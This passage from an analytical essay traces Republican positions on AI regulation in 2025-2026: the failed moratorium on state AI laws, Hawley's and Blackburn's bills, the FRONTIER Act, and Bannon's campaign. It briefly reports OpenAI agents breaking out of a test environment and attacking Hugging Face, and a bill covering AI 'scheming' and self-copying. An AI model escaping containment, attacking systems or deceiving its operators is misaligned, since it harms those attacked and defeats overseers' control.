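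The agreement lasted about a day. Steve Bannon and other activists pressed Blackburn's office to abandon it, and on June 30 she did. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reprinted her statement, which said that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She argued that Congress had passed no national law on children's safety or privacy and should not block the states that had acted until it did, though she did not reject preemption itself.

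Cruz and Blackburn gave the Senate different accounts of who had killed the deal. Cruz said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" the night before and that outside interests had then opposed it. He named China, the Democratic governor of California, two Democratic politicians from Los Angeles and New York, a teachers' union leader and transgender groups, but no Republicans. Blackburn answered that the language had failed to protect "our Governors", state legislators, attorneys general and members of the House who had objected to it. By then, seventeen Republican governors, more than half of the party's governors, had written to Congress against the moratorium.

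Cruz gave his colleagues an elite cue by placing supporters of state AI laws on the left and opponents on the side of Trump and the country. A forecaster from 2023 would have recognized that cue. But Republicans on the Senate floor that night also heard a conservative from a very Republican state describe the same laws as protection for children and musicians.

### What a 99–1 vote can show

Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He told the Senate he recognized that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", and he suggested using a voice vote, which does not record individual votes, to adopt Blackburn's amendment striking the whole provision. Blackburn insisted on a roll call. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) log shows that voting began at 4:09 a.m. on July 1 and the result came at 4:24. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision, with Cruz in favor and only Thom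 Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, opposed.

Cruz's vote alone shows that the total can't be the number of senators who wanted states to regulate AI. He had proposed the moratorium, rewritten it and defended it a few minutes earlier. Once he knew it would fail, voting to keep it would have gained him nothing and given a future opponent material for an advertisement about children and chatbots. The same reasoning applied to any other Republican who favored preemption. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies both parties, told Woolf that everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there."

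Cruz also claimed that the five-year moratorium "would have passed easily" a few hours earlier. If he was right, at least fifty Republicans were willing to suspend state AI laws on the evening of June 30, and nearly all of them voted the other way before dawn without changing their minds. He had an obvious motive to exaggerate, and it's hard to see how a deal with votes to spare could collapse because one senator left it. The roll call doesn't show how many Republicans would have backed the compromise, since Cruz never let it come to a vote.

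A better measure is the number of Republican senators who opposed the moratorium when it could still have passed. The public record shows six. Woolf lists Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels, and ML Strategies lists Hawley and Blackburn. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) adds Susan Collins as a sponsor of the amendment to strike it, and a later page of the Congressional Record adds Lisa Murkowski as a cosponsor.

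| Republican senator | Opposition apart from the final vote |
|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (Missouri) | Announced opposition and promised an amendment to remove the moratorium |
| Rand Paul (Kentucky) | Joined the revolt against the provision |
| Ron Johnson (Wisconsin) | Joined the revolt against the provision |
| Marsha Blackburn (Tennessee) | Announced opposition, agreed to the compromise, then left it and led the amendment to strike |
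| Susan Collins (Maine) | Sponsored the amendment to strike |
| Lisa Murkowski (Alaska) | Cosponsored the amendment to strike |

Six is a minimum, because others may have objected privately or in statements that drew less notice. Including Murkowski may give too much weight to her claim that she objected beforehand, since she could have added her name once the outcome was clear. The six also did not all want the same thing. Paul and Johnson are better known for opposing federal power and spending than for wanting to regulate companies.

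Six of the 53 Senate Republicans, about 11 percent, were more than enough to strike the moratorium, because all 47 Democrats opposed it. With three Republican defectors, the amendment to strike it would have failed on a 50-50 tie, so four were needed to pass it by 51 to 49. The 2025 revolt shows that a small group of Republicans can block the administration when Democrats are united and the majority is narrow, but it doesn't show that most Republicans agreed with the group.

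The lopsided vote suggests that Republicans thought it was politically risky to oppose state AI laws in public. Senators are often willing to vote nearly alone on principle, but only Tillis did so here, even though the president had approved of the compromise and a wealthy industry wanted it. The risk would have been smaller if the party had already united against regulation.

### From the defense bill to the executive order

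By November 2025, the administration's Republican allies in Congress were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to oppose. They had tried the same strategy with a different bill that summer. Opponents in both parties objected again, and the final defense bill left preemption out.

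Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in the federal broadband program. Cruz had used the same program in June, so the president was attempting by order something close to what the Senate had refused to enact.

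An executive order has less force than an act of Congress. A president can instruct federal lawyers to sue and can try to attach conditions to grants, but a state's law stays in force until a judge strikes it down or the state's legislature repeals it. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued since the week of the signing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

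In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be invalid to the extent it conflicts with federal regulation. Butler's group, EPIC, replied that the commission can't preempt state law either.

The pressure may have had an effect anyway. In 2024, Colorado passed the broadest state law on AI. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people about their use of AI. EPIC complained that the replacement removed many of the original's safety and testing requirements. The suits can't be the whole reason for the change, because the legislature had already amended the law once and businesses in the state were among its critics.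 Polis is a Democrat, so support for weakening AI rules is not limited to Republicans.

### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law, which was Blackburn's stated reason for opposing it. In March 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Unlike the moratorium, this implied that there would be a federal standard. Around the start of June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Voluntary reviews fall far short of regulation, but they were a change from 2025, when his administration was dismantling the reporting system Biden had left behind.

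Days later, on June 4, three House Republicans, led by Jay Obernolte of California, and three House Democrats, led by Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, and one safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

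On July 23 the same six members introduced a narrower bill taken from the draft, the FRONTIER Act. It is the most demanding AI bill in this dispute to carry Republican names. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how it would work:

- It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
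- The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to give a licensed outside body continuous access to their records so that it can judge whether their precautions are adequate.
- If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could restrict or suspend its development or use, at first for 45 days. Violating such an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

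The bill sets a lower bar for "catastrophic risk" than most people who warn about AI do. An incident in which a model helps cause fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, would qualify. Because of the bill's size thresholds, no startup without a billion dollars to spend on AI would face the audits, which addresses one of Sacks's complaints. In a statement carried by Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said that the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead.

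In return, states would lose the power to impose new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The drafters were targeting laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could keep laws protecting minors, general laws, and rules for people who use or deploy AI, which together covered most of what Blackburn and the governors had defended in 2025.

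Preemption thus no longer separates supporters of regulation from opponents as neatly as it did in 2025. A Republican who votes for the FRONTIER Act would be voting both to override state laws and to put binding limits on the largest AI companies. If most Republicans in Congress voted for it over the companies' objections, that would count heavily against the prediction. So far, three Republicans have sponsored it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no action since.

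In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before, but not likely to do it quickly. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that by the end of that month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. In early December 2026, no federal statute yet preempted state AI laws.

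Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Companies would get no relief from the strictest states' laws, which is most of what the administration has sought since the moratorium. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences among state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a national standard. Trump would have to sign it, or enough Republicans would have to join Democrats to override his veto.

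## Fear of AI or hostility to technology companies: Senators Hawley and Blackburn

Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn helped defeat the moratorium in 2025, and both have since proposed federal limits on AI companies. How strongly their positions count as evidence against a forecast about catastrophic risk depends on whether they object to AI itself or to the technology companies.

Their complaints fall into four groups, which differ in what would resolve them. The first is about harm to children and creators, and it would be resolved if minors couldn't use dangerous chatbots and if musicians and writers controlled their own work. The second is about lost jobs and higher power bills, and it calls for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them and data centers that pay for their own electricity. The third is about corporate power, and it would be weaker if thousands of small firms owned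 the same technology. The fourth is about catastrophic risk from AI itself, which would remain even if the companies were small, honest and considerate of their neighbors, because a model that its developers can't control is dangerous whoever owns it.

### Hawley's speeches

Hawley made his fullest statement on AI on June 2, 2026, to about 500 people at an American Compass gala in Washington. He published a version in First Things as *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*. He named three "fronts": labor, data centers and children. On labor, he would give workers rights over how their employers use AI, keep human drivers in commercial trucks, and reserve some work for people, such as dispensing medication and arguing in court. On data centers, he would forbid new ones until the companies agree to supply their own power and protect local water. He cited Festus, a Missouri town of 12,000, where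 voters removed every council member up for re-election a week after the council approved a $6 billion data center.

Hawley saw the question of who decides behind all three fronts, and his answer was that a handful of companies were gathering unprecedented wealth and political power. He called AI "a tool", neither good nor evil in itself. Someone who feared losing control of AI could not consider that description complete, since a tool doesn't pursue goals of its own. The essay does not mention human extinction.

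His other statements from before the fall of 2026 are similar. In a September 2025 speech, quoted in Senator Hawley's office's *ICYMI* (2025), he warned of millions of Americans out of work and said AI was entrenching the world's most powerful people. When an interviewer asked him in February 2026 about the greatest risks of AI, he said the audience knew more than he did about "the technical risks, about the national security risks", and that he would put job loss at the top (Compact, *Josh Hawley We Must Bend AI to Serve the Good*). A week after the gala, Hawley (2026) addressed "safety" by name in *Hawley Op-Ed* and wrote that AI's most dangerous frontier was in "your child's bedroom". Later that month he criticized Amazon and other AI giants in front of the Teamsters union, as Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) reported.

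Judging by these speeches, Hawley held three of the four objections and had little interest in catastrophic risk. His language changed in September 2026, after an accident at OpenAI involving about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). That July, the agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Hawley opened an investigation through the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which he chairs. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by October 1. His letter cited three Anthropic researchers who had just said publicly that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade.

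Hawley did not say whether he believed the estimate. In his letter, quoted in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), he refers to "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" and asks, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" That question makes sense for a hacked bank but less sense for extinction, because no one would survive to bring a claim.

He used the same approach at a hearing on September 30. One witness, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, urged the government to slow companies' pursuit of AI that improves itself. Hawley himself focused on product liability. He argued that companies should be responsible if they recklessly build agents that crash a hospital's systems, because "at the end of the day, they're a product", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). By then he was taking catastrophic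 risk seriously enough to investigate it, but he treated it as one more thing for which powerful companies should be held responsible.

### Hawley's bills

Hawley took up the dangers of advanced AI much earlier in his legislative work. In September 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a framework for a law that would have required companies building sophisticated general-purpose models to register with a new independent body and obtain a license. To keep the license, companies would have had to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The body could have audited them, and people harmed by AI could have sued. The framework was an outline, without legal text or specific fines, but it is still the strongest of his proposals on frontier AI because it would have let a regulator refuse a license.

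The two senators' later bill has less force. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) contains the full text, which Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025. It applies to anyone developing a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act. It would work as follows:

1. Within 90 days, the secretary of energy would set up a testing program.
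2. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, their training data and their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).
3. The program would offer classified tests, including attempts to break a model's safeguards by people as skilled as sophisticated attackers. It would estimate how likely the model is to cause an "adverse AI incident".
4. The developer would receive a report on the risks found.
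5. Within 360 days, the secretary would recommend permanent rules to Congress, including standards and licensing.

A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill bars developers from releasing a model if they stay out of the program, but it doesn't bar them from releasing one that does badly in it. A company could receive a report describing an extreme danger and put the model on sale the next day. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the ban would not have stopped it from running them, though it would have had to give the government information about them.

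The bill's definition of an adverse incident covers loss of control, use by foreign enemies or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people who design or operate it. It also covers "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, so Hawley's worries about jobs and monopolies appear even in his main bill on catastrophic risk. If superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks and might evade their control, seemed likely, the program would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization".

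Hawley's bill to protect minors from AI chatbots, the GUARD Act, has made the most progress. He introduced it on October 28, 2025, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). Companies would have to check users' ages and keep everyone under 18 off AI companions, which are chatbots built to act as a friend or partner. Every chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human and has no professional credentials. Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them toward self-harm or violence. Ground News' *Senate panel advances bill to curb AI chatbot ‘companions’ for kids* puts the penalty at $100,000, a small sum for the largest AI companies.

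Civil liberties groups thought the bill's language was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Roll Call's *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill* (2025) reported that the original version gave families no right to sue. Hawley said at the time that more enforcement was needed.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Hawley wrote with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in November 2025, would require still less of companies. Large employers and federal agencies would report regularly to the Labor Department on how AI affects their workforces, including layoffs, and the department would publish the results. Employers could still replace any number of workers with AI. The bill would mainly give Congress better evidence on whether AI is eliminating jobs.

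Several other bills would make it easier to sue or prosecute companies. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that injured people could bring product liability claims (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI*). Hawley's office presents a July 2025 bill with Blumenthal as a way for creators to act against companies that train AI on pirated work (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, 2025).

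The newest of these bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act, responds directly to agents that hack. Hawley introduced it with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, and it would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

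In February 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act to address power bills. It would require data centers to have their own power source and to disclose their electricity and water use. After Republicans lost the midterms, Hawley went further and called for a national moratorium on data centers (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026).

### Blackburn's record

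Blackburn's work on technology is mostly about children and musicians. She and Blumenthal have sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act since 2022. It would require social media companies to take reasonable care that the design of their services doesn't contribute to harms such as suicide, eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. She also sponsors the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. They could sue anyone who makes unauthorized copies, and platforms would have to remove the copies on request.

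Blackburn's deal with Ted Cruz over the moratorium is a good indication of her priorities. It made exceptions for some state laws on children and artists' voices, but none for laws on catastrophic risk. Her statement on abandoning the deal did not mention the dangers of frontier AI. She also had reason to think about Tennessee's musicians and legislature, since she announced a run for governor that August.

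In 2026 she drafted a federal framework that goes well beyond these subjects. She named it the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, an acronym whose full version refers to eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos", the same complaint about state laws that Cruz and the White House had made. The table of contents published by her office lists rules for children's online safety, the whole GUARD Act, and then a title on AI systems in general. That title has sections headed "Obligation to participate; enforcement and penalties" and "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", wording that closely matches the two main sections of Hawley's evaluation bill.

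Blackburn disagrees with Trump on what AI companies should have to do, since compulsory government testing goes beyond anything he has proposed, but not on preemption. In 2025 she had objected to blocking state AI laws before Congress passed its own protections, and her draft would supply those protections. Naming it after the president suggests that she hoped to win his support.

### Old opponents of Big Tech

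Both senators were fighting technology companies long before ChatGPT. As Missouri's attorney general, Hawley opened an investigation of Google in 2017. In the Senate he proposed requiring large platforms to prove their political neutrality to keep their legal protection from lawsuits over users' posts, and in 2021 he published the book *The Tyranny of Big Tech*. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting, lists more recent targets, including Flock, which makes traffic surveillance cameras. A skeptic could say that the senators' opposition to AI is just an extension of their hostility to technology companies.

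A lot of evidence supports this view. Both senators first sought age checks and the right to sue as remedies against social media, and the companies involved are often the same. Hawley's standard example of corporate wrongdoing is a leaked Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. In October 2026, he and Blumenthal asked Google about its efforts to market AI to children in classrooms, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Josh Hawley continues push against AI companies' inroads into schools* (2026). He would probably have responded in much the same way to any other product aimed at schoolchildren.

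The evaluation bill is harder to explain as hostility to technology companies. It defines scheming and calls for a study of whether models can copy themselves, and the politics of social media gave no reason to include either. It also covers developers according to how much computing they use, with no exemption for small companies, so it isn't aimed specifically at the giants. However, sponsoring a bill takes little effort, and Blumenthal's influence or a well-informed aide could account for the wording. In the nine months after introducing it, Hawley gave major speeches on AI without mentioning the bill's main subject. Hostility to technology companies seems to explain most of what the two senators have done, but not the bill that matters most for catastrophic risk.

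Even where the skeptic is right, that does little to vindicate the forecasters. They expected business money and a dislike of regulation to pull Republicans toward the AI companies, but did not allow enough for the Republicans who already disliked those companies. This hostility is one reason the party did not unite, though it may be a poor guide to some of AI's dangers. If criminals misuse a model that anyone can download, for example, there may be no rich technology company to blame.

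### Which proposals would reduce catastrophic risk

A proposal can make a catastrophe less likely even if its sponsor had a different concern. One standard for judging such proposals comes from a September letter to Senate leaders by Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative Institute for Family Studies (ARI 2026). The groups wrote that, at a minimum, any federal law should have the government set binding safety standards, have independent evaluators examine advanced models, and leave states free to pass stricter rules.

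| Proposal | Main objection it answers | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 licensing framework | Catastrophic risk, corporate power | Large, if the regulator refused licenses to unsafe developers |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Catastrophic risk | Moderate: finds dangers but can't block a release because of them |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Corporate power, catastrophic risk | Some: rewards precautions against hacking by agents |
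| AI LEAD Act | Corporate power, harm to children | Small: companies pay after people are hurt |
| National data center moratorium | Power bills | Uncertain: could slow development or move it abroad |
| GRID Act | Power bills | Very small |
| GUARD Act, Kids Online Safety Act | Harm to children | None |
| Training-data bill, NO FAKES Act | Harm to creators | None |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Lost jobs | None directly |

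The evaluation bill meets the groups' demand for compulsory testing but falls short on standards, which the energy secretary would only recommend. Its main benefit would be that officials would learn directly what the models can do, so Congress would not have to depend on what companies choose to disclose.

Liability is harder to assess. A company that expects to pay for damage will spend money to prevent it, and the precautions that stop an agent from breaking into a bank may also help stop it from doing something worse. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so it will tend to spend too little on preventing disasters that would bankrupt it. Criminal law has another weakness. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's hearing that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written with human defendants in mind. He urged Congress to make developers strictly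 liable, meaning that victims would not have to prove fault.

The data center moratorium is the proposal most likely to affect catastrophic risk by accident. Frontier AI needs enormous computing power, so a long national halt to construction could slow American companies considerably. It could also lead them to build in other countries, where American officials would have less control over them. Hawley has defended the moratorium on grounds of cost and local consent. If companies supplied their own power and water, his stated reasons would no longer support a halt.

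### How many Republicans follow them

Republican support for regulating AI is strongest on harm to children. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 on April 30, 2026. All 12 Republicans on the committee voted for it, including Cruz, who had written the moratorium, and Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep it. Katie Britt of Alabama was a lead sponsor. Hawley told Fox News that the committee had withstood a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (*Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed*). In June he complained of pressure to block a full Senate vote on the bill, which will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

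Other Republicans share Hawley's concern about electricity bills, though they want less than he does. Newsweek reported that Roger Marshall of Kansas would "certainly support" local moratoriums, and that Jon Husted of Ohio wrote a bill to make technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure their data centers need. Husted's bill stalled in the Senate, but Trump said he would have signed it. A Republican can therefore criticize the cost of data centers without opposing the president. Matt Hasan, an economist interviewed by Newsweek, distinguished a coalition "demanding accountability" from one prepared to halt construction across the country, and Husted belongs to the first group.

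Support is thinnest for the bills on advanced AI. The bill tracker in AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists one Democratic cosponsor for the evaluation bill and no Republican cosponsors. But at least one other Republican, Blackburn, was willing to adopt the idea in her draft. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were asking congressional leaders for a vote on the bill and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

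The Republicans at Hawley's hearing on rogue agents gave him limited support. Rick Scott of Florida spoke mainly about the threat from China. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears and then said the country must keep innovating. Ashley Moody of Florida came closest to Hawley, asking witnesses how Congress might require companies to report incidents. None of the three had to vote, so the hearing gives only a rough idea of where they stand.

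The bills fared differently partly because of Senate procedure. The GUARD Act went to the Judiciary Committee, where Hawley sits, while the evaluation bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. The lack of a vote there may reflect Cruz's views more than those of the other 52 Republican senators. The missing cosponsors are better evidence of their views, because a senator can cosponsor a bill without the chairman's permission.

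### Hawley's presidential ambitions

Hawley may run for president in 2028, and AI would give him a campaign issue. Kuttner (2026), in *The Post-Trump Republican to Watch (and Watch Out For)*, treats him as a contender whose vision for the party differs drastically from those of his rivals. Hawley has urged other Republicans to see the political advantage in the issue. In Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, he says they should be the party "absolutely standing on the side of working people" and of vulnerable children. He also attributes his views there to conversations with parents whose children had been harmed.

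The June speech fits the theory of ambition well. According to The Dispatch, in a piece excerpted by American Compass, Hawley was careful not to criticize Trump, but his remarks were an implicit attack on Vice President Vance's position on AI and ties to Silicon Valley investors. Vance would be an obvious rival for the nomination. Members of Vance's senior staff were in the room. The speech drew "raucous applause", according to IFS's *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026).

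Ambition explains Hawley's emphasis better than it explains his whole record. A candidate looking for votes would talk about children, jobs and electricity bills, as he does. Such a candidate would have had less to gain from proposing a licensing system in 2023, when few voters were thinking about AI, or a testing program that attracted no Republican cosponsors. Hawley may have been preparing years ahead, but he could have built the same reputation with the chatbot bill alone.

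Even if Hawley is calculating, his position is evidence against the expectation that Republican voters will side with the industry. It would mean that an experienced politician who needs those voters in primaries has concluded that they will reward him for opposing AI companies. That would be stronger evidence than sincere concern, which would show only that one Republican senator worries about AI. He could be misjudging the voters, though, and he has not campaigned on the risk of extinction. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist, told Politico that politicians who take up the issue will probably reach voters "beyond their base", which would help Hawley more in a general election than in a primary.

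## Populist broadcasters and activists against the technology industry

The conservative media that Republican voters follow strongly affect whether they hear a case like Hawley's. The best-known opponent of the AI industry in those media is Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who hosts the *War Room* podcast. He and his allies send elite cues to Republican voters, as politicians do, and also press politicians directly. They helped stop the moratorium in Congress but have had less success with Trump, who in May 2026 called off an AI order hours before he was due to sign it.

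### Steve Bannon's objections

At the end of 2025, Bannon called AI "the central issue of our time" in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*. He dismissed the right's bitter quarrel over Israel as "high school cafeteria" stuff by comparison. His interviewer, Jon Stokes, is a conservative Christian who co-founded an AI company and disagrees with much of what Bannon says about the technology.

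Bannon's most practical objection is about jobs. AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*, which summarizes an Axios report, says he warned that a fast, lightly regulated expansion of AI would destroy Trump's presidency. Trump's keenest supporters feared that AI and robots would ruin the working-class voters who had elected him. Some of the evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That prediction is about office workers, so it only partly supports Bannon's argument. Stokes points out that Amodei has a financial reason to make it, because investors will pay more for a company that might replace the whole workforce. But Stokes says his own company no longer hires programmers below the most senior ranks.

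Bannon objects to the billionaires because nobody elected them. He told Stokes that the "tech bros" control the country. He also says their data centers are draining aquifers. Stokes replies that American data centers account for roughly 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater consumption, though he concedes that their use can matter where water is scarce. He thinks critics on both left and right talk about water mainly to weaken the billionaires.

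Bannon's third objection is to superintelligence. He told Stokes that "we are summoning the demon", a phrase Elon Musk used about AI in 2014. Bannon had made the same comparison earlier in 2025, during the backlash against Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Raw Story's *'MAGA is getting worried'*. He means it partly in a religious sense, because he believes that people building such a machine are trying to do what only God should. He also makes the secular argument that "you can't unwind this". Congress can repeal a bad tax law, but voters in a later election may not be able to take decisions back from machines that already make all of them.

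Stokes thinks Bannon is describing the same threat as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a machine able to improve itself would soon far surpass people and then kill everyone, probably as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. They think it hardly matters who builds the machine, because nobody could control it. Bannon's complaint about billionaires instead assumes that the owners of AI will control it and use it to rule. He hasn't needed to choose between these fears, because he can answer both by demanding that the government approve powerful models before their release.

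By September 2026 Bannon also wanted companies to slow AI development, and he explained why in an NPR interview with Inskeep (2026), *Steve Bannon shares why he think AI development needs to be slowed*. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a left-wing independent, had just proposed a ban on superintelligent AI (Axios, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the two agreed that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington was acting too slowly.

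### Other conservative media figures

Few other right-wing media figures criticize AI as sweepingly as Bannon. Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News host, objects to data centers. On a podcast quoted in The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*, he asked why he should go without electricity or water "because the machines need it". Wynton Hall, the social media director of the news site Breitbart, told Politico that conservatives worry about child safety, mental health and transhumanism, the belief that technology can carry people beyond human limits. *Trump's Biggest Fans Furious at His Embrace of AI* quotes Hall alongside the activist Laura Loomer, who was furious that Trump had invited Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates to dinner, a complaint that had little to do with AI.

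Joe Allen, who covers technology for *War Room*, objects to AI on religious grounds. He told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind is "among the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. Yet according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, he has never been convinced that AI will lead to collective ruin and thinks some of the warnings are exaggerated. Someone can therefore denounce AI in apocalyptic language without believing that it poses a catastrophic risk.

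Other conservative outlets defend the industry or attack its critics. Berrien argues in *Fake MAGA?*, published by the Daily Wire, that an anti-AI group with a conservative label is really a vehicle for the left. Jordan Schachtel, who has written for the Blaze and Breitbart, describes data centers as the start of a new American industrial revolution. Stokes himself doesn't believe in superintelligence and compares the talk of demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire. Blaze Media published this even though its founder, the radio host Glenn Beck, had signed a call to ban superintelligence. A Republican who follows conservative media will therefore hear both sides.

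### The call to ban superintelligence

Beck and Bannon both signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released on October 22, 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The second is public support, which Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) describes as the public demanding the technology. By its next newsletter, the institute had counted almost 65,000 signatures, and it listed Beck and Bannon among the political and media figures.

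The ban is a stricter demand than anything in Hawley's bills, because its two conditions might never be met. But signing committed Bannon and Beck to very little. The statement named no bill or enforcement agency, did not ask signatories to oppose politicians who disagreed, and did not restrict existing AI. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon join forces against superintelligence development* notes that the statement praised AI's benefits and listed dangers ranging from "human economic obsolescence" to extinction. Someone worried only about jobs could therefore sign it sincerely.

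Both men later endorsed a broader set of principles, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026. The organizations behind it include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a Future of Life Institute official who was delighted to have Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper cautioned that these new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

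### Humans First

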